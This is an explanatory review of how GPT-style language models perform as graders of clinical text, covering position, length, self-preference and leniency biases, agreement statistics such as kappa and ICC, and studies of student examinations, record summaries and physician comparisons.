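# Biases of GPT-4-style models when grading clinical and medical text, and how far they can be corrected

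## How a language model grades medical text and how its bias is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a growing amount of medical text, including replies to patients, summaries of hospital records and lists of possible diagnoses. They also grade such text. Researchers give a model a text and instructions for marking it, and the model returns a score or a verdict. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model used this way is a *model judge*. Most model judges in medical research have been general-purpose chat models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors, not specially adapted to medicine.

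A model judge can make systematic errors. For example, it may score long answers or text from related models too high. Such errors matter more than occasional slips because developers use the judge's judgments to compare medical systems, and a few research groups already train new models on them. Researchers usually check for bias by having physicians rate some of the same texts. These ratings form the *physician reference*, and bias is a consistent pattern in how the judge's ratings differ from it.

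### Why models took over much of the grading

Physicians grade slowly, and their time is expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Lingyao Li, Deyi Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert grading as the gold standard but also as a limit on how much text anyone can evaluate. The older automatic measures are cheap, but they count overlapping words, which is a poor guide to medical correctness. For example, "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "You cannot take ibuprofen with warfarin" have opposite meanings but differ by a single word.

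Close checking also takes many separate judgments. Chung and colleagues, whose work Lingyao Li and colleagues include, split accounts of hospital stays into single statements and checked 13,290 of them. A model can do this cheaply. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a general test of five judges, put the cost at about 0.1 cents per verdict for a cheap configuration and 1.5 cents for an expensive one. At those rates, 13,290 verdicts would cost about $13 to $200. The practice has spread quickly. Of the 134 studies, 7 are from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

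### The prompt, the verdict and three formats

A model judge receives a prompt, which is ordinary text. An invented example:

> A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asked whether ibuprofen is safe for knee pain. The reply was: "Yes. Ibuprofen works well for knee pain. Take it with food." Grade the reply for safety from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe) and give a one-sentence reason.

The judge might return:

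> Score: 1. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, and the reply gives no warning.

Researchers often add a *rubric* (written grading criteria) or a *reference answer* (an expert's answer used as the standard). Some also supply a clinical guideline or extracts from the patient's record.

The warfarin prompt is an example of *pointwise scoring*, in which the judge grades one text on a scale. This is by far the most common format in medicine, used in 42 of the 49 healthcare studies that Chenyu Li, Zohaib Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Its weak point is the scale, because one judge's 4 may be another's 3. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries from 1 to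 100. The models' scores clustered on values such as 90 and 95 and rarely fell below 60. When GPT-4 gave several scores in one reply, its score for a summary's coherence nearly determined its next score, for factual consistency (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.32 for human raters). Medical rubrics often ask for accuracy, safety and empathy scores together, so one score could easily influence the next there too.

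In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, without using a rating scale. This takes more verdicts than scoring each answer separately, because ten systems make 45 pairs per question, or 90 verdicts if each pair is judged in both orders. The order of the answers may also influence the verdict, and the method seems to magnify small differences in style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and asked again. About 35% of verdicts flipped with pairwise comparison, compared with 9% with pointwise scores. The judges were Llama and Qwen models, so the exact figures may not apply to GPT.

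Some of that steadiness may come from failing to distinguish between answers. When Tripathi and colleagues compared answers of equal quality, pointwise judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge that gives most decent answers the same score has few preferences to reverse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which popularised model judges, had already warned that single scores can miss subtle differences between answers.

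The third format breaks quality into *yes-or-no criteria*, each of which a text either meets or does not. For the warfarin reply, one might be "warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding". The judge sees only one answer, so order cannot affect its verdict, and there is no scale on which scores can bunch. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges still favour their own output in this format, although much less than in pairwise comparison. A judge can also still be generous, accepting "be careful with painkillers" as a warning about bleeding where a stricter one would not.

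### Noise and bias

Some disagreement between a judge and a physician is random, since the judge may return a 3 and then a 4 for the same prompt. Stureborg and colleagues measured this variation with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated scores from the 2023 version of GPT-4 for the same summaries reached 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human experts.

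Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a judge's scores miss by about one point in either direction, at random. The average over 100 answers will typically be off by only a tenth of a point. If the judge scores every answer one point too high, the average will be one point too high no matter how many answers it covers. Running the judge repeatedly therefore reduces noise but not bias. A *judge panel*, in which researchers average the verdicts of several models or put them to a vote, can reduce bias as well as noise, but only to the extent that the models are biased in different directions.

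### The main biases and how to find them

**Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers test for it by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. When Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Their remedy, which is still common, is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

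Newer models may have less position bias. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and scored position bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. No judge scored above 0.04. But the two answers in this test were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict. The 2023 judges also called ties on identical answers, yet their verdicts were inconsistent when the answers differed slightly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reversed the order of two different answers and found that some judges still changed their preference. It therefore seems too early to stop testing each pair in both orders.

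**Length bias** is a tendency to grade longer answers higher regardless of content. Researchers test for it by varying an answer's length while keeping its content the same. For example, adding a paragraph to the warfarin reply that repeats that ibuprofen relieves knee pain should not raise its score. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. Soumik later found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. On a scale from -1 to 1, where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o -0.04 (close to neutral) and Claude Sonnet 4 -0.12 (a slight preference for brevity). A correction that improves one model's grading could therefore make another's worse.

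**Self-preference** is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants, and *family preference* is the same tendency toward related models' output. To test for self-preference, different judges grade the same answers. If a GPT judge rates a GPT answer well above what other judges and physicians give it, but does not do so for other models' answers, self-preference is the likely reason. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, but considered the sample too small to establish whether GPT-4 favours itself.

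A judge shows **leniency** when its scores are systematically higher than the physician reference and **severity** when they are systematically lower. Either bias appears as a difference between the judge's mean score and the physicians' mean score. The wording of the prompt can change how lenient or severe a judge is. In a study of medical training cited by Lingyao Li and colleagues, a model examiner marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter.

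Leniency is easy to mistake for self-preference, since a lenient judge also over-scores its own answers. To separate the two, Pombal and colleagues measure how often a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own answers fail, then divide that by how often it does so for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria in both cases has a ratio of 1, which indicates leniency without self-preference. If it wrongly passes 30% for its own answers and 20% for the others, the ratio is 1.5, and the excess over 1 reflects self-preference.

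Researchers have paid less attention to formatting. Soumik gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred the formatted version (+0.40 to +0.76), while GPT-4o preferred it only slightly (+0.10). On a sample of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. The judges' preference for formatting was the largest bias in the experiment, and it could raise the grades of a chatbot that formats its medical advice neatly.

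### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which judge and physician give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is common. Suppose a physician and a judge each mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Physician: acceptable | Physician: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: acceptable** | 90 | 5 |
| **Judge: unacceptable** | 5 | 0 |

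They agree on 90 replies out of 100, which sounds good. Yet the physician found five unacceptable replies and the judge passed all five.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. Here each grader calls 95% of replies acceptable. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random, at those rates, would both say "acceptable" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of cases and both say "unacceptable" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance alone gives an agreement of 0.905. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

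kappa = (0.90 - 0.905) / (1 - 0.905) = -0.05

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, so this judge has shown no ability to tell good replies from bad ones. Suppose instead that half of the replies are unacceptable. The two graders agree on 40 good and 40 bad replies and disagree on the other 20, of which each grader accepts 10. Raw agreement drops to 0.80, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.60.

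Lingyao Li and colleagues point to a real case with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attribute the gap to one rating being much more common than the others. They may be right, but the balanced example gives almost the same two numbers, so the gap alone does not prove that explanation. Kappa is also unstable when bad answers are rare. If the judge in the table had caught one of the five unacceptable replies and wrongly failed four good ones, kappa would have been 0.16.

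The *AUC* suits judges that give scores instead of verdicts. It is the probability that the judge scores a random good answer above a random bad one, with ties counting half. Suppose physicians call three answers good and two bad, and the judge gives the good ones 5, 4 and 3 and the bad ones 4 and 2. Of the six good-bad pairs, the judge orders four correctly, ties one and gets one wrong, so the AUC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Chance level is 0.5.

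*Rank correlation* measures how closely two raters agree on order, whatever scale each uses. Suppose physicians give five answers the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the judge gives the same answers 6, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The judge has swapped the two worst answers and ordered the rest correctly. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the differences in rank, is 0.9. Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of answers. The judge orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is (9 - 1) / 10 = 0.8.

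The AUC and rank correlation both look strong, although the judge is clearly lenient. Its average score is 7.0 and the physicians' is 5.2, a *mean offset* of +1.8. Neither measure detects this offset, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. An offset is the easiest bias to correct, at least on average. In *calibration*, researchers adjust the judge's scores to the physicians' using a sample that both have graded. Subtracting 1.8 here makes the two means equal, but the worst answer, which may matter most in medicine, still scores 4.2 where physicians gave it 2.

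Published figures vary widely on all these measures. Among the studies that Lingyao Li and colleagues could compare, raw agreement with experts ran from 0.66 to 0.96 (13 studies, median 0.83), kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 (10 studies, median 0.78) and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 (13 studies, median 0.69). The tasks differ so much that the medians are a poor guide to how any particular judge will perform. Even a small change in the material can lower agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

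### When physicians disagree

All of these measures treat the physician reference as correct, but physicians often disagree with each other, which limits what agreement with them can show about a judge. If two physicians each reach the right verdict on 85% of answers and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other about 75% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with either of them on only 85% of answers and be marked wrong on the other 15%. A judge that agrees with a physician 75% of the time could therefore be as good as a second physician, and the agreement rate doesn't show which of the two was wrong when they differed.

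In practice, graders often disagree more than this. MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests for language models, used a panel of three model judges. The panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians, a measure of agreement between scores on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47, and the clinicians' correlation with each other was 0.43. Chenyu Li and colleagues cite a similar overlap between the two kinds of agreement in HealthBench, a set of graded medical conversations, and note that none of their 49 studies separated a judge's errors from legitimate differences of clinical opinion. So a judge that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other may be grading well, or the task may be too vague for anyone to grade consistently.

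Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine the physicians' ratings. In a study that Lingyao Li and colleagues describe, the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easier because the judge has several chances to match.

Early optimism about GPT-4 as a grader rested on a comparison of this kind. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of pairwise verdicts, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The graders were mostly graduate students and the questions covered general topics such as writing, mathematics and coding, so the result is not evidence of how well GPT-4 grades medical text.

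### What medical studies have tested

Medical researchers have mostly not tested for these biases, although much is known about them in general. A scoping review (a survey that maps what a field has studied) by Chenyu Li and colleagues covers 49 studies up to January 2026. GPT-family models served as judges in 36 of them, and 27 of those used no other model family as a judge. Thirty-six studies, not necessarily the same ones, reported no bias testing of any kind.

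| Bias | Studies that tested for it (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Position | 3 |
| Self-preference | 2 |
| Length | 1 |
| Demographic (such as a patient's race or gender) | 1 |
| Formatting | 0 |

The demographic figure is uncertain because the reviewers elsewhere describe such testing as completely absent. They also found no study that checked whether judges distinguish adequately between minor and life-threatening errors. Thirteen studies had no human validators, and the others had a median of three.

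Some of these judges may be sound even without a bias test. But high agreement with physicians does not replace that test, because a judge could match physicians on most answers and still skew a close comparison between two systems if one of them writes longer replies or shares the judge's developer.

### Gaps that judge and graded model share

Because GPT models are so heavily used as judges, Chenyu Li and colleagues also worry about what they call the shared ignorance problem. Models from one family are trained on much the same text, so they probably have the same gaps, and a judge cannot mark down an error that it does not detect. If a GPT model gives an outdated dose for a rare disease and the GPT judge has learned the same dose from its training text, the answer gets full marks. If the grades are also used to train new models, the training would reward the error each time. Li and colleagues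 expect such gaps to cluster in rare diseases, in patient groups that the medical literature covers poorly and in care outside Western hospitals.

This differs from self-preference, and the usual test of switching to another judge can miss it. Switching exposes a bias toward one model family's output, but if the new judge has the same gap, both will pass the same wrong answer and their agreement will look reassuring. A larger panel has the same weakness. In the reviewers' example, three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but about 11% of the time with an assumed correlation of 0.6, which removes most of the benefit.

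The figure of 0.6 is a guess based on a finding by Kim and colleagues. Across more than 350 language models, they found that when two models both get a question wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. That rate is not quite the same as a correlation. Because the finding covers models from many developers, it suggests that using a judge from another family, as the reviewers recommend, would reduce the problem without removing it.

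The argument is plausible but mostly untested, since none of the 49 studies set out to measure shared gaps in medical grading. It goes too far if it implies that no comparison with physicians could reveal them, because physicians who know the right dose will mark the answer wrong and visibly disagree with the model's grade. But the sample has to include the rare disease, and a few validators reviewing ordinary cases may never see it.

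A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, but only if it comes from outside the model. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics answers, it accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and was then shown that solution as a reference. This helped because GPT-4 could do the mathematics. If a model has learned a dose wrongly, its own reference answer would repeat the mistake, so the reference has to come from a physician or a current guideline.

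## GPT-4 as grader of student examinations and record summaries

Two 2025 studies give opposite impressions of how well OpenAI's models grade medical text. ChatGPT-4's scores for medical students had almost no relation to the physicians' scores, while a later OpenAI model came close to the physicians when grading summaries of patient records. The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause explains the gap, but related experiments make some explanations more likely than others.

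### Students' clinical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination, a student interviews and examines a stand-in patient while examiners mark the performance. *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in Japanese with 11 fifth-year students. Each student spent 12 minutes with a patient who complained of abdominal pain, then 15 minutes writing notes with possible diagnoses and a plan. Four physicians, working in pairs, watched the videos and read the notes, and each pair settled its disagreements by discussion. ChatGPT-4 received the notes and a transcript of the interview, but no video. The physicians and ChatGPT-4 used the same criteria to grade six skills from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent).

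| Skill | ChatGPT-4 (median) | Physicians (median) | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and communication | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| History taking | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Physical examination | 4 | 4 | -0.03 |
| Patient notes | 6 | 4 | -0.09 |
| Clinical reasoning | 5 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Management | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 0.00 |

The medians show that ChatGPT-4 was lenient, but not whether it could tell strong students from weak ones. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) addresses that question. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the students:

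ICC = variation between students / (variation between students + variation between graders + remaining error)

A value near 0 means that almost none of the variation reflects differences between students.

Crowding scores at the top of a scale lowers the ICC because it removes differences between students. Suppose physicians give five students 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 6. If a judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it is one point too lenient, but the ICC is still 0.83. The ICC drops to 0.14 if the judge gives them 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, even though it never places a weaker student above a stronger one. Subtracting the average excess of 2.2 points from these crowded scores would raise the ICC only to about 0.4, since four of the five students would still have the same score.

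ChatGPT-4's scores were crowded in this way, with the middle half of its totals between 29 and 31 out of 36, while the middle half of the physicians' totals ran from 20 to 26. But crowding and leniency cannot bring the ICC to zero if better students still tend to get higher marks, and here they did not. Subtracting six points from every total, the simplest form of calibration, would align the medians but would not make the scores more informative. The estimate is rough because there were only 11 students, but even the top of the confidence interval for the total, 0.20, would be poor agreement.

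Yokose and colleagues suggest that the missing video inflated ChatGPT-4's scores. This is plausible for physical examination, because a transcript doesn't show whether a student pressed the abdomen correctly. The missing video explains the other results less well. The largest gaps were in notes and management, which ChatGPT-4 graded from written notes that the physicians also read. Communication depends heavily on tone and gesture, yet the gap there was not statistically significant. The researchers also propose that the physicians may have marked down notes that didn't match the interview. They recommend a fairer comparison that includes physicians who grade from transcripts alone.

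GPT-4 has done much better on similar material. Lingyao Li and colleagues cite a benchmark, based on an examination of the same style, in which GPT-4 graded how well language models gathered information from patients. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the experts' scores. However, the models' whole performance was text, and a correlation does not show whether GPT-4 graded more leniently than the experts.

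### Summaries of patient records

The favourable result comes from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Before testing any judge, Croxford's group had built a rating form for physicians, PDSQI-9, described in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). Physicians rate eight attributes on five-point scales: whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, whether it cites the notes it draws on, and whether it synthesises information instead of listing it. A ninth item records whether the language is stigmatising. Seven physicians who used the form agreed with an ICC of 0.867.

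GPT-4o and two open models had written the summaries, which condensed real notes from three to five earlier visits per patient to help a physician prepare for a new appointment. Croxford and colleagues used 160 of the 200 summaries for development and tested the judges on the other 40. Each judge received the full notes, the summary, the rating form and the specialty of the physician who would read the summary. It graded every summary seven times, and the researchers compared its median scores with the physicians' medians.

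The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Its ICC with the physicians was 0.818, compared with 0.730 for GPT-4o. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. In one example, the physicians gave a summary 2 out of 5 for synthesis. GPT-4o gave it 5 for grouping the medical themes well, while o3-mini gave it 2 for listing separate facts without identifying the acute problem.

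The ICC of 0.818 cannot be compared directly with the ICC of zero from the student examination. Yokose and colleagues used a version that counts leniency as disagreement and applies to single scores. Croxford and colleagues used a version that ignores a constant offset between graders and applies to the average of two sets of scores, which makes it higher. Converted to single scores, 0.818 becomes about 0.69.

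The figure also seems to pool the different attributes, since its confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as narrow as one would expect from 300 ratings, not from 40 summaries. Pooling can inflate the measured agreement. If most summaries are clear but few synthesise well, a judge that scores clarity high and synthesis low will agree with physicians to some extent, even if it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one.

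Because this ICC ignores offsets, it can also hide leniency. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, had almost the same ICC (0.730 and 0.733), but Mixtral typically scored a point above the physicians. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for offsets, was 0.574 for GPT-4o and 0.429 for Mixtral. Even o3-mini was slightly lenient. Its median difference from the physicians was zero, but it scored higher than they did more often than it scored lower.

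Croxford and colleagues also checked GPT-4o for self-preference, since it had written some of the summaries. In 55% of ratings of its own summaries, GPT-4o gave a score at least one point lower than Mixtral's. This is weak evidence of impartiality because Mixtral was generally lenient.

### Attempts to improve the judge

Croxford and colleagues tried several ways to bring the judges closer to the physicians:

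| Judge | Method | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Instructions only | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Five examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Discussion between agents | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions only | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Five examples | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Instructions only | 0.733 | 0.429 | +1 |
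| Mixtral 8x22B | Fine-tuning | 0.740 | 0.440 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Fine-tuning and preference training | 0.746 | 0.459 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.356 | -0.047 | -2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning and preference training | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0 |

**Few-shot prompts**, which here included example summaries with physicians' scores, made little difference to o3-mini's agreement with physicians and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. A single example cut the ICC of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.332 to 0.004. Examples may be more useful for narrower tasks such as finding omissions, which a later section covers.

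The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral and Llama (trained them further on examples of the task) to reproduce individual physicians' scores. To make the judges less lenient, they then added preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. The better response contained the physicians' median scores, and the worse one contained the same scores raised by a point.

Preference training helped Llama by raising its scores, although it was intended to lower them. After the initial fine-tuning, Llama's scores were two points below the physicians'. Even after preference training, it agreed with them less than GPT-4o did with no added training. Mixtral hardly changed and remained a point too lenient. This may be partly because its learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) was a thousand times smaller than Llama's. The researchers also had too little computing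 power to try many settings, so preference training might still correct leniency in a strong judge with better settings.

In **multi-agent discussion**, several copies of a model debated the scores, some instructed to score high and others low, and a coordinating model made the final decision. This lowered the ICC for o3-mini, tripled the cost to 16 cents, and did worse than a single judge in every version with GPT-4o agents. In one failure, the physicians gave a summary's organisation 3 out of 5, as did o3-mini alone, which flagged an event at the wrong point in the timeline. In the discussion, even the agent instructed to score low gave it 5, and the coordinator adopted the consensus score.

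One advantage of the discussion was that its errors fell about equally above and below the physicians' scores, whereas o3-mini alone tended to be lenient. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the discussion, because the researchers ran each discussion only once to save money but took the median of seven runs for a single judge, which removes some of the noise.

### A GPT-4-turbo judge of short summaries

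Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, had GPT-4-turbo compare pairs of summaries instead of scoring each one on a scale. It judged summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and conversations on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. To limit the number of comparisons, they paired each model's summary only with one from GPT-3.5, so ten systems would need 9 instead of 45. They also ran every comparison in both orders to counter position bias.

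This judge, as mentioned earlier, agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds. If three experts and a judge all chose at random between "first", "second" and "tie", the judge would match at least one expert about 70% of the time. With five experts, the figure would be 87%. The experts in the study all gave the same verdict in only 19% of cases. Chen and colleagues found that more detailed guidance in the prompt brought GPT-4-turbo closer to the experts, but it is hard to establish how good the judge is when the experts are so divided.

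### Hallucinations and other errors that judges miss

Lingyao Li and colleagues also report that LLM judges of clinical summaries do poorly on hallucinations (invented or false content), redundancy, coherence and grammar. This finding does not concern GPT-4. It comes from a Moscow pilot study, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), which used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-14b and Mistral-small-24b, so that a hospital could run the judges on its own computers without sending out patient data. Six other models each summarised 30 Russian-language patient records for radiologists, and groups of experts graded the 180 summaries.

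Mistral was the better judge. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 for relevance, but at only 0.22 for coherence and hallucinations. The experts found nine hallucinations in the 30 summaries by one model, and each judge caught two of them. One error that a judge missed was a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C.

Some of the failures were classification errors. In one case, a summary gave the patient's age as unspecified although the record listed it as 77. The judge flagged the mistake in its comments but deducted points for grammar and terminology instead of hallucination. A developer who looked only at the hallucination scores would have missed it.

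Scores clustered near the top of the scale here too. Qwen3-14b gave nearly perfect scores to the summaries of a larger Qwen model, with a mean of 5.0 for avoiding redundancy, compared with 3.6 from Mistral and 3.2 from the experts. Qwen3-14b also scored other models' summaries higher than Mistral did, so much of the difference was probably general leniency rather than a preference for its own model family.

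### Checking a text claim by claim

A model may miss fewer errors if it checks each claim in a text separately. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with direct grading on 40 electronic consults from Stanford, in which a physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient and gets a written reply. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and three physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 answers did and 20 did not.

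In direct grading, a judge model read the GPT-4.1 answer and the specialist's reply and gave a single verdict. DeepSeek R1 did best, with a kappa of 0.75 (35 of 40 verdicts correct), and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.70. In the claim-by-claim method, a model split each GPT-4.1 answer into about 25 claims and checked them against the specialist's reply. An answer passed if the reply supported at least 80% of its claims. This method reached a kappa of only 0.40 (28 of 40 correct).

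The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict, but the claim-by-claim method gave every claim equal weight. An answer could match the specialist on 20 minor points, recommend the wrong drug and still pass. The specialists' replies also did not address 49% of the claims, so there was nothing to check those claims against.

Claim-by-claim checking works better when the question is whether a record supports each statement. Lingyao Li and colleagues report 89% agreement with experts for Chung and colleagues' study of hospital stays. The method might also have caught the false temperature in the Moscow summaries, because the judge would have had to look up that number. Researchers would need to give more weight to claims that affect treatment when combining these checks into an overall grade.

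Wu and colleagues describe the best direct judges as comparable to physicians. They note that individual physicians had kappas of 0.69 to 0.90 with the majority vote, but each physician's own vote counted toward that majority, which inflates the figures. Kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.34 to 0.59, while DeepSeek R1's kappa with each physician was 0.55 to 0.65. On this fairer comparison, DeepSeek R1 agreed with the physicians at least as well as a fourth physician might have, although the margin of error is wide with only 40 cases.

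### Why the results differ

A judge needs the source record to detect an invented symptom, but having the record does not guarantee good grading. The judges in Moscow had the patient records and still missed most hallucinations. The student examination is a poor test of whether access to the source text explains grading quality, because ChatGPT-4 was most lenient on the written notes, which it could read in full.

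**The precision of the scale** seems to matter less than one might expect. Croxford and colleagues advise describing every point on a scale concretely, but the student examination had written criteria for each score. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Vasilev's, tested scales directly in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*. They had six newer open models grade summaries of 30 records on scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. No scale was clearly best, and those with more points produced more erratic scores. Mistral gave the completeness of one summary 6 out of 7 but 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults. For most criteria, agreement was highest when the prompt described only the ends of the scale or none of it.

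**Variety in the graded material** has more support. The 11 students were at the same stage of training and faced the same patient, so they probably differed only modestly. Croxford's summaries came from three models of unequal strength, and differences between attributes apparently also raised the ICC. Wu's cases were evenly split between agreement and disagreement, which favours a higher kappa.

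Vasilev and colleagues similarly attribute their low correlations on grammar and coherence to most summaries being good in both respects. This explanation fits grammar, for which five of the six models averaged at least 4.3 out of 5, but not coherence, for which the averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.4, nearly as wide a range as for relevance. It also doesn't fit hallucinations, which the experts found in 10% to 40% of summaries, depending on the model.

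Results also depended on the judge model. Croxford and colleagues gave all their judges the same material, and the ICC ranged from below 0.2 for the weakest models to 0.8 for o3-mini. The student examination study used an older model than any of the OpenAI judges in that comparison. Language may also have contributed, since the two least favourable studies were in Japanese and Russian, but neither repeated its test in English.

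### Results on newer models

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, and GPT-4o and o3-mini are also outdated, but medical researchers have been slow to switch to newer models. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the studies that Lingyao Li and colleagues reviewed, used in 34 of 134.

The student examination result comes from the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4, which graded each student only once and could not process video, so it is a poor guide to how a current model would grade the same students. The evidence for using models to judge record summaries is broader, since several models did well and o3-mini still reached an ICC of 0.710 on a second set of 31 summaries from another hospital database. Wu and colleagues also found that grading electronic consults directly worked better than checking them claim by claim with all four judges they tried, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

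The Moscow findings on redundancy and coherence largely held when Borisov and colleagues tested newer open models. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is about 0.5 for two unrelated sets of scores. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, agreement on the five-point scale was 0.75 for relevance, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.50. For coherence it was 0.58, equivalent to only 0.16. All six judges were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so the result applies more to hospitals that must keep data in-house than to those that can use the strongest commercial models.

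## Physicians and model judges compare answers to real clinical questions

In the Real-POCQi study (June 2026), physicians and three model judges compared the same pairs of answers that several AI systems gave to questions from everyday practice. The two groups generally preferred the same system but ranked the others differently.

### The physicians' comparisons

Real-POCQi ("Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries") is a public set of 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that draws on the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use the tool, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The questions span 30 specialties and come from a single week in June. One asks how soon after delivery a woman with prediabetes should have her long-term blood sugar rechecked. A model slightly reworded each question to avoid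 verbatim copies.

OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and the three general-purpose models could search the web. A physician from the matching specialty then saw two of the answers in random order, identically formatted and without the systems' names. The physician compared them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability (how easy an answer is to check) and completeness, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" for each. The study included 1,156 comparisons by 149 physicians, of whom 100 saw only the text of the answers and 49 also saw the citations.

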